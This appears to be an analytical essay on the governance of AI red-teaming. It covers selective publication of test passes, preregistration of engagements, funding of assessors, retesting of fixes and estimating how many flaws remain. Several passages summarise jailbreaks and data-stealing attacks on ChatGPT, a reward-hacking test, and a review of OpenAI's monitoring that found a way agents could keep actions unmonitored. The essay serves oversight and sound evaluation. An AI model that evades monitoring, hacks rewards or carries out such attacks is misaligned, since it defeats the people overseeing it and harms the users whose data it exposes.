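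According to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, participants found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards. They also found some categories in NIST's risk framework too vague to be useful. The organisers completed a report, but it had not appeared when The Decoder wrote about it in 2025.

The reasons are allegations, mostly from anonymous sources. Several told *WIRED* that officials wanted to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected political resistance to topics connected with diversity. Another theory was that the government had become more interested in weapons of mass destruction. A former NIST employee said such studies had been very difficult to release even under President Biden. NIST and the Department of Commerce declined to comment.

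Kennedy and colleagues' paper and NIST's published results from the wider pilot don't replace the report, because neither shows what the attackers in Arlington broke.

The count of 139 failures is of little use without the report, because it doesn't show how the failures were spread among the systems, how serious they were, or how many attempts they took. Company representatives attended, so the systems' owners could at least start fixing them, but a business that had built a product on Llama didn't have that opportunity.

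If officials withheld the report because of the change of administration, they might have withheld a favourable one too. The public then lost information, but the published results are not necessarily biased. The public record becomes misleading when publication depends on the result.

### What a published pass is worth

Suppose a safe system passes an engagement 90% of the time and an unsafe one 40% of the time. A pass is 0.9/0.4 = 2.25 times as likely from a safe system as from an unsafe one. A customer who began with even odds should, after seeing a pass, think there is a 69% chance that the system is safe.

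But suppose the sponsor ran five independent engagements and published one pass without mentioning the others. It could do this unless all five ended in failure, so the probability that it has a pass to publish is

- 1 − 0.1<sup>5</sup> = 99.999% if the system is safe;
- 1 − 0.6<sup>5</sup> = 92.2% if the system is unsafe.

The ratio falls to about 1.08, and the customer should raise the probability that the system is safe only from 50% to 52%. The announcement is word for word the same in both cases. The complete record would have been far more informative:

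| Passes in five engagements | What the complete record favours |
|---|---|
| 5 | Safe, by 58 to 1 |
| 4 | Safe, by 4.3 to 1 |
| 3 | Unsafe, by 3.2 to 1 |
| 2 | Unsafe, by 43 to 1 |
| 1 | Unsafe, by 576 to 1 |
| 0 | Unsafe, by 7,776 to 1 |

An unsafe system passes two of five engagements on average. Its sponsor could advertise a genuine pass, even though the complete record would be damning.

This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Five departments of the airline might each commission a test, and the marketing department might quote the one that went best. The calculation also assumes that the tests are independent. Any correlation between them would move the ratio back towards 2.25.

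An airline that fails a contest, fixes the leak and passes the next contest has used red-teaming as intended, and the pass is evidence about the repaired agent. Customers still need to know about the earlier failure so they can ask whether the airline fixed the weakness or only blocked the particular attacks that exposed it.

Secrecy also hurts honest sponsors. A customer who thinks the airline is equally likely to have run one engagement or five should treat a published pass as favouring "safe" by only 1.44 to 1. An airline that ran only one loses much of the credit it deserves, because it can't easily prove there were no others.

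#### Registering engagements in advance

Commissioners could solve much of this problem by registering each engagement before it starts, as medical researchers do with clinical trials. Each entry would list the version under test, the threat model, who the attackers are and how many hours they will have, how breaks will be counted, who may redact the report, and when the results will be published.

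Registration makes a missing result informative. Suppose sponsors publish only passes. If the register lists an engagement and no result appears by the promised date, customers can infer that the system probably failed. A failure is six times as probable with an unsafe system (60%) as with a safe one (10%). Without a register, customers can't distinguish a hidden failure from an engagement that never took place. If only half of sponsors commission an engagement, the lack of a published result is only 1.45 times as probable with an unsafe system as with a safe one.

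A few weeks before its pilot was due to start, Transluce announced the subject, the terms and its intention to publish a report. Because that intention is public, people can ask why if no report appears.

An entry in a public register could reveal an unreleased product or tell criminals when a company is busy with a test. The sponsor could avoid this by filing a sealed entry with a third party that opens it later. It is harder to stop a sponsor from rehearsing informally and registering an engagement only once it expects to pass. Only someone with access to the company's internal records could reliably detect that, so a register would work best alongside a private audit.

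### What disclosure standards cover

Published standards cover how testers ran an evaluation better than they cover who controlled the report. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), recommends that evaluators be transparent by default and state at least the test's purpose, the method, the model and its settings, the uncertainty and limitations of the results, and potential conflicts of interest. It also recommends a confidence interval for almost every evaluation. For example, 83 correct answers out of 100 are compatible with an accuracy of 74% to 89% on similar questions.

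Following these recommendations would have improved many of the published engagements. But evaluators can follow all of them without stating whether the developer could veto or redact the report, or how many other tests the developer had commissioned. A published report of a pass could therefore meet every recommendation without revealing that the system had failed four other tests.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science has ten members, including Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. In December 2025 it changed its focus from AI safety institutes to the science of measurement. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, its guidance for outside evaluators, explicitly excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results. It does recommend that evaluators who revise their method during a test record each change,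 the reason for it and its effect on the results. This would also help red-teamers, because readers could then see whether they had kept adjusting the test until the system passed.

Transluce plans to document its working conditions under AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, which should help fill the gap left by the Canadian list. The airline could do the same in a few sentences stating who paid, who set the scope, who could change the text, whether the testers were free to mention important cuts, and what other engagements it had commissioned that year.

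Disclosure like this takes little time, but a voluntary standard can't override a confidentiality agreement. Before signing, testers would have to insist on the right to disclose, and a small firm that needs the work may not be able to refuse a contract without it.

### Other sources of money

In *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, Koivula and Tlaie (2025) propose that AI companies pay into a common fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. They base the proposal on the German TÜV system of technical inspection, which began after a boiler exploded at a brewery in 1865 and local entrepreneurs founded an inspection association.

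Each company might contribute 0.05% of its capital spending on general-purpose AI to a fund run by an independent nonprofit. Koivula and Tlaie estimate that this would be roughly $10 million to $50 million for each of the largest companies, based on spending of $19 billion to $100 billion. Assessors who worked with one company would have to rotate after a set period.

The fund's main benefit is that a company could no longer replace a critical assessor with a friendlier one. But the money would still come mainly from the industry, and Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' own association, could set up the fund. A dissatisfied company might stop contributing unless the law required it to continue.

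Pooled funding also wouldn't give assessors access or the right to publish. METR accepted no payment for the Hugging Face investigation, yet OpenAI still set its scope and could redact the report. Koivula and Tlaie recognise that money alone is not enough, so they also call for guaranteed access and a protected channel for assessors to report attempted interference.

A tester can also pay for its own public tests, as Gray Swan says it does for its Frontier Hazard Tracker. Developers then have no contract that would let them suppress a bad result. But they may still be important to Gray Swan's other work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind helped sponsor its 2025 contest, and the tracker now includes models from some of these companies.

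One sponsor's model, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash, did badly in the tracker's test of reward hacking. That is some evidence against favouritism, but readers should still know about the sponsorship. Self-funding also limits what a company can test. Gray Swan can pay to attack models that anyone can use, but it can't buy access to a developer's internal systems, and it has to fund its free tests from other income.

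### What should stay secret

Some details should stay out of a public report, whoever pays for it. ISED warns that full disclosure about jailbreaks would give the public a step-by-step guide to attacking the tested models. Test questions about weapons or cyberattacks can themselves be dangerous. Developers may also train later models on published test questions, and good scores on those questions would then mean little.

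ISED recommends different reports for different readers. Developers may need the full details of a weakness to repair it, and governments or other trusted bodies can receive sensitive material under suitable controls. The public would get a general description of the method and data, perhaps with invented examples. Evaluators would keep a large share of their test questions private to limit contamination.

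These recommendations make results harder to check, because outsiders can't repeat an attack they haven't seen. A second trusted team could repeat it privately and publish only whether it worked. That would reduce the risk of a mistaken result, though the public would still have to trust both teams.

The danger that criminals will use a published attack rarely justifies withholding the result. Customers want to know which version the testers attacked, how long they tried and how often they succeeded, and a company can publish that without the text of the attacks. An airline, for example, could report that two of 30 contestants obtained a stranger's booking, and give the attacks only to its engineers.

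The monitoring review at OpenAI may be an exception. The 61-page report focused on estimating how much of the agents' work OpenAI monitors and whether agents could disable the monitoring. Even a single percentage from it might help an attacker, or an agent trying to avoid detection, so OpenAI had a reasonable case for publishing only a summary. A sentence from METR and Redwood stating whether OpenAI had removed anything important seems much less likely to have helped an attacker.

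## How long a published result stays true

Suppose an airline publishes an honest and complete report, in which two of 30 contestants obtained a stranger's booking details from the AI agent it launched on 3 March. A customer who reads the report in September can't assume the figure still holds. The airline has presumably fixed the leaks, the company that supplies the model may have updated it, and fraudsters have had six months to practise.

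Some of these changes make the old result too pessimistic and others make it too optimistic:

| Change after publication | How the old result compares with the current risk |
|---|---|
| The airline repairs the flaws | It overstates the risk from the reported attacks, but may understate the overall risk if the repair created new flaws |
| The model, its instructions or its safeguards change | It may overstate or understate the risk |
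| Attackers learn, from the report or from practice | It understates the risk |
| The reported attacks enter a newer model's training data | It overstates the risk from those attacks but is no guide to the risk from others |

A clean result loses value with every update, even if each update is unlikely to do harm. Suppose the result left customers 90% confident that the agent can't leak a booking. If each monthly update has a 5% chance of introducing a leak, and no update removes one, their confidence a year later should be 0.9 × 0.95<sup>12</sup>, or about 49%.

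A published result can also go out of date because attackers improve, even if the agent doesn't change. Contestants who failed to break an agent in March could try only the methods they knew then. If someone publishes a better method in June, the agent becomes easier to break. A detailed report can speed this up by giving attackers a method to copy.

Training a model on published attacks helps users if the model learns to resist them, but it makes the attacks less useful as a test. Brundage and colleagues want companies to promise not to view, keep or train on auditors' test material without consent. They also suggest that auditors add canary data, which are distinctive entries that can later be used to check whether a model was trained on the material. These measures can protect a private test set, but not attacks published on the web.

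A fixed set of attacks becomes dated even when nobody trains on it. According to SC Media's *GPT-5 jailbreaks reported despite OpenAI's new safety-training method*, GPT-5 did about as well as two earlier OpenAI models on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test. But after GPT-5's release in August 2025, several groups of researchers reported breaking it with different attacks. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) recommends fixed sets for comparing systems, but holds that a red team should also find new failures. Its automated attacker therefore writes new attacks during each run, and the paper measures how much each successful attack differs from known ones.

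### Three ways to retest a repair

Suppose the airline's agent leaked a booking because two passengers had the same surname, and engineers added a check to prevent this. The easiest retest is to replay the attacks that worked before. If they now fail, the repair stops those attacks, but a contestant who words the request differently might still get through.

Even a replay of the same attack has to be run more than once to show whether a fix worked. The attack that US government testers built against ChatGPT Agent in 2025 worked about half the time. With no fix in place, an attack like that would still fail five times in a row about 3% of the time. To be 95% confident that a fix had reduced its success rate below 5%, testers would have to see it fail 59 times in a row.

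In an informed retest, the testers know what the engineers changed and try to get round it. They might ask the airline's agent about passengers with the same birthday instead of the same surname. This shows whether the engineers removed the weakness or only blocked one route to it. It also imitates real attackers well, because they can often work out from the agent's new behaviour what has changed. But testers who concentrate on the repair won't find an unrelated fault in the refund rules.

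In a fresh engagement, new attackers test the whole system without focusing on the repair. They can find flaws that the original attackers missed or that the repair created. This is the most expensive of these retests, but it is the only one that can support a new estimate of how often attackers succeed, because the others deliberately target a known weakness.

Researchers who study software inspection, in which people read code or design documents to find errors, made similar distinctions decades ago. In *Evaluating Capture-Recapture Models with Two Inspectors*, El-Emam and Laitenberger (1999) distinguish between following up on whether the document's author dealt with each reported problem, reviewing the changes and whatever depends on them, and inspecting the whole document again. They mention a Hewlett-Packard survey in which more than half of respondents had never reinspected anything.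 Companies seemed to treat the follow-up as a substitute for reinspection.

### Repairs that outsiders did and did not test

In a summer 2026 review of monitoring at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told them it had since patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times reports that METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

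Outsiders have independent evidence that the vulnerabilities existed, but they have to rely on OpenAI's statement that it patched them. The statement is plausible, because OpenAI had a strong incentive to repair the safeguards and its engineers had a 61-page report to work from. But "patched" could mean that the engineers had replayed the attacks, or that someone had tried hard to get around the repairs.

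The review was also three months old when the public learned about it on 22 October. METR and Redwood had assessed the monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, and OpenAI was already expanding it. According to CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system*, they estimated that the system was set up to cover 75% to 94% of what OpenAI's internal agents did when running on GPT-5.5 or a model at least as capable. If the expansion went well, these figures were too low by the time they were published, and outsiders could not have known by how much.

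METR was similarly brief about repairs after its exercise at Anthropic in March. It said it had found several new vulnerabilities and that some of them "have since been patched". Readers could infer that others were still open, or at least that METR didn't know of a repair. METR added that none of the vulnerabilities severely undermined the main claims in Anthropic's risk report.

The security company Radware did something close to an informed retest of ChatGPT, though OpenAI had not commissioned it. On 18 June 2025, Radware reported a flaw that could expose users' email. OpenAI patched it in early August, according to ThaiCERT's *"ShadowLeak" Vulnerability Exposes Gmail Data via ChatGPT Deep Research* (2025). In January 2026, Radware (2026) announced another attack that could steal users' data and that, according to eWeek's *A 'Zombie' AI Attack Shows How ChatGPT Can Leak Your Secrets*,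 got past OpenAI's existing protections. OpenAI had patched the new flaw in December, according to OECD's *ZombieAgent Vulnerability Enables Data Theft and Account Takeover in ChatGPT* (2026).

Radware sells security products, so it benefits from alarming announcements, but OpenAI evidently thought both flaws were worth repairing. For about four months after the first patch, OpenAI could have truthfully said it had fixed the original flaw, while a related attack was still possible. Replaying the original attack would not have revealed the related one. Radware's researchers presumably knew how OpenAI had responded to their first report, which gave them a good starting point for finding the second flaw.

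The new attack also used ChatGPT's ability to remember things about its users. If the airline later lets its agent remember customers between conversations, it might create a similar weakness, which the March contest could not have tested for.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

After repairing every flaw the contestants found, the airline wants to know how many they missed. If two teams independently attack the same version of the agent, the overlap between their findings gives a rough estimate.

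Suppose one team finds 40 flaws, the other finds 30, and 12 of these are the same. The second team has found 12 of the first team's 40 flaws, or 30%. If it was equally likely to find any flaw, its 30 flaws should also be about 30% of all the flaws in the agent. The estimated total is therefore

*N* = (*n*<sub>1</sub> × *n*<sub>2</sub>) / *m* = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

where *n*<sub>1</sub> and *n*<sub>2</sub> are the numbers that the two teams found and *m* is the number they have in common. Together the teams know of 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 flaws, so about 42 are still unknown.

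Biologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. They catch some, mark them, release them, and see how many of the next catch have marks. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models for Estimating Software Defect Content* (Briand, El-Emam and colleagues, 2001) traces its history in software. In 1972 Mills proposed planting artificial errors in a program and using the share that testers found to estimate how many real errors they had missed. A year later Basin used two testers instead and treated one tester's findings as the marked errors. *Estimating Software Fault Content Before Coding* (Eick, Loader and colleagues, 1992) introduced the method to inspections.

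A single estimate looks more precise than it is. Thelin, Petersson and Runeson (2002), in *Confidence intervals for capture-recapture estimations in software inspections*, prefer intervals for this reason. For the airline, a standard approximation gives a 95% interval of roughly 75 to 145 total flaws, so about 17 to 87 could still be unknown. Small samples also bias the formula slightly, and Chapman's correction lowers the estimate from 100 to 97.

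#### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula assumes that all flaws are equally easy to find. In practice, both teams tend to find the easy ones, which makes the overlap large and the estimated total small. Suppose the agent really has 200 flaws:

| | Number of flaws | Found by team 1 | Found by team 2 | Found by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40 | 24 (60%) | 18 (45%) | 10.8 |
| Hard | 160 | 16 (10%) | 12 (7.5%) | 1.2 |
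| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

On average the teams would report the same numbers as before, and the airline would again estimate 100 flaws, but 142 would be unknown instead of 42.

Another engagement would hardly help the airline tell these cases apart. Once the 58 known flaws were repaired, a new team as good as the first would find about 17 more if there had originally been 100 equally difficult flaws, and about 19 if there had been 200 of mixed difficulty. Finding that many wouldn't mean that the agent had become less safe, because the airline should expect about 17 new findings even if every repair worked.

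Briand and colleagues checked the method against inspections in which NASA professionals reviewed documents with 15 to 29 known errors. The estimates were usually too low. They considered a formula satisfactory if its estimates were typically within 20% of the true number, with no occasional wild errors. None of the formulas they tried met that standard with fewer than four inspectors.

El-Emam and Laitenberger are more optimistic about using just two inspectors, because they ask only whether the estimate leads to the right decision about inspecting again. They simulated 48 combinations of error difficulty and inspector skill, 1,000 times each. Chapman's version of the estimate led to better decisions than the usual practice of never reinspecting. In their example, a team finds 20 of 30 errors, and an estimate that is 20% too low still leads to the right decision.

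The answer depends on the standard the airline sets. It appears to have found 58% of its flaws, just above the 57% that El-Emam and Laitenberger give as the average for code inspections. At their stricter standard of 70%, it should commission another engagement. If there are really 200 flaws, it has found only 29% and meets neither standard.

Red-teaming adds some difficulties. If two teams start from the same published attacks, their findings will overlap too much, which lowers the estimate further. If one team works in Portuguese and the other works only with attachments, their findings will overlap too little and the estimate will be too high. The airline must also decide when two successful attacks exploit the same flaw, which is harder than deciding whether two people found the same mistake on page 12 of a document. It also mustn't repair anything between the two teams' attacks, or the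 overlap will shrink for a reason unrelated to the number of flaws.

### Results that expire

Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks, and they want assessments to be kept up to date. They propose that every finding list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, the safety configuration and how users reach the system, and define what counts as a material change. Such a change would automatically flag or downgrade the finding until somebody reviews it.

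How often auditors repeat a check would depend on how quickly the thing they are checking changes. Governance and safety culture might need a deep review once or twice a year, while a new release or a serious incident would trigger its own review. Automated monitoring would cover settings and user behaviour, which can change at any time. For the airline, this could mean reviewing who approves refunds once a year, red-teaming again before each new model, and rerunning every known attack each night.

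Other industries already do some of this. Organisations with an information-security certificate must maintain their controls continuously, and aviation organisations must apply to amend their approval if a change means they no longer meet the requirements. But developers may update AI systems far more often than manufacturers change other regulated products, and Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus on what should trigger a new review. The airline would rarely have a valid result if every change to the agent's instructions cancelled it. But if only a new model cancelled it, the airline could switch off the reply filter and keep advertising its clean result.

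Conditions like these depend on the system, so they don't account for attackers' progress. Brundage and colleagues also suggest a time limit, which is a crude solution. If a clean result expires after six months, some new methods of attack will appear before then, but the airline won't still have the result on its website three years later.

When a system changes materially, it would be safer to let only clean results lapse automatically, and to treat a reported break as still possible until a retest shows otherwise. If breaks lapsed too, a company could get rid of an embarrassing finding by updating its model.

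Some publishers already date their results clearly. METR put the assessment window, 16 February to 16 March 2026, at the top of its Frontier Risk Report. OpenAI warned that its tests of GPT-5.4 on recent user conversations "reflect a particular point in time". The online system card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models now opens with a notice that the system is no longer in production. Customers also need a notice when a company changes the safeguards around a model it still sells.

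#### Rankings and standing bounties

When a result expires, a continuously updated ranking can still give customers some current evidence. FAR.AI can add new models to its leaderboard, and Gray Swan to its Frontier Hazard Tracker, by attacking them in the same way as the old ones. But the scores are for the models that developers sell, so they can't show whether the airline's own filter still works after an update.

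The organisers of a ranking also have to choose between keeping the same attacks and updating them. Developers may train against attacks that stay the same. But if the organisers replace the attacks, they have to retest older models to compare them with new ones, and some of the older models may no longer be available.

Brundage and colleagues suggest a different kind of public tracker, which an oversight body would run and update after material changes. It would show each company's stated policies, the regulations that apply, the lead auditor and the latest audit conclusions. This would help customers see whether an assurance still applied, but only if companies reported their changes or auditors detected them.

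A standing bounty is an open-ended offer to pay anyone who breaks the current system. It suits a system that changes often, because attackers can try each new version as soon as it appears, using any methods they have learned since the last one. A paid claim is good evidence of a flaw, but a long period without claims is harder to interpret because the company may not know whether anyone was trying.

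Updates also weaken the evidence from a period without successful attacks. Suppose skilled attackers spend 300 hours a month on the airline's bounty and find nothing for ten months. If the agent hasn't changed, the rule for failed hours puts the average effort needed for a break at 1,000 hours or more, with 95% confidence. If the airline replaced its safeguards a month ago, attackers have spent only 300 hours on the current version, and this lower bound falls to 100 hours. The airline would have to publish how many hours attackers have spent since the last change, as well as the number of months without a claim.
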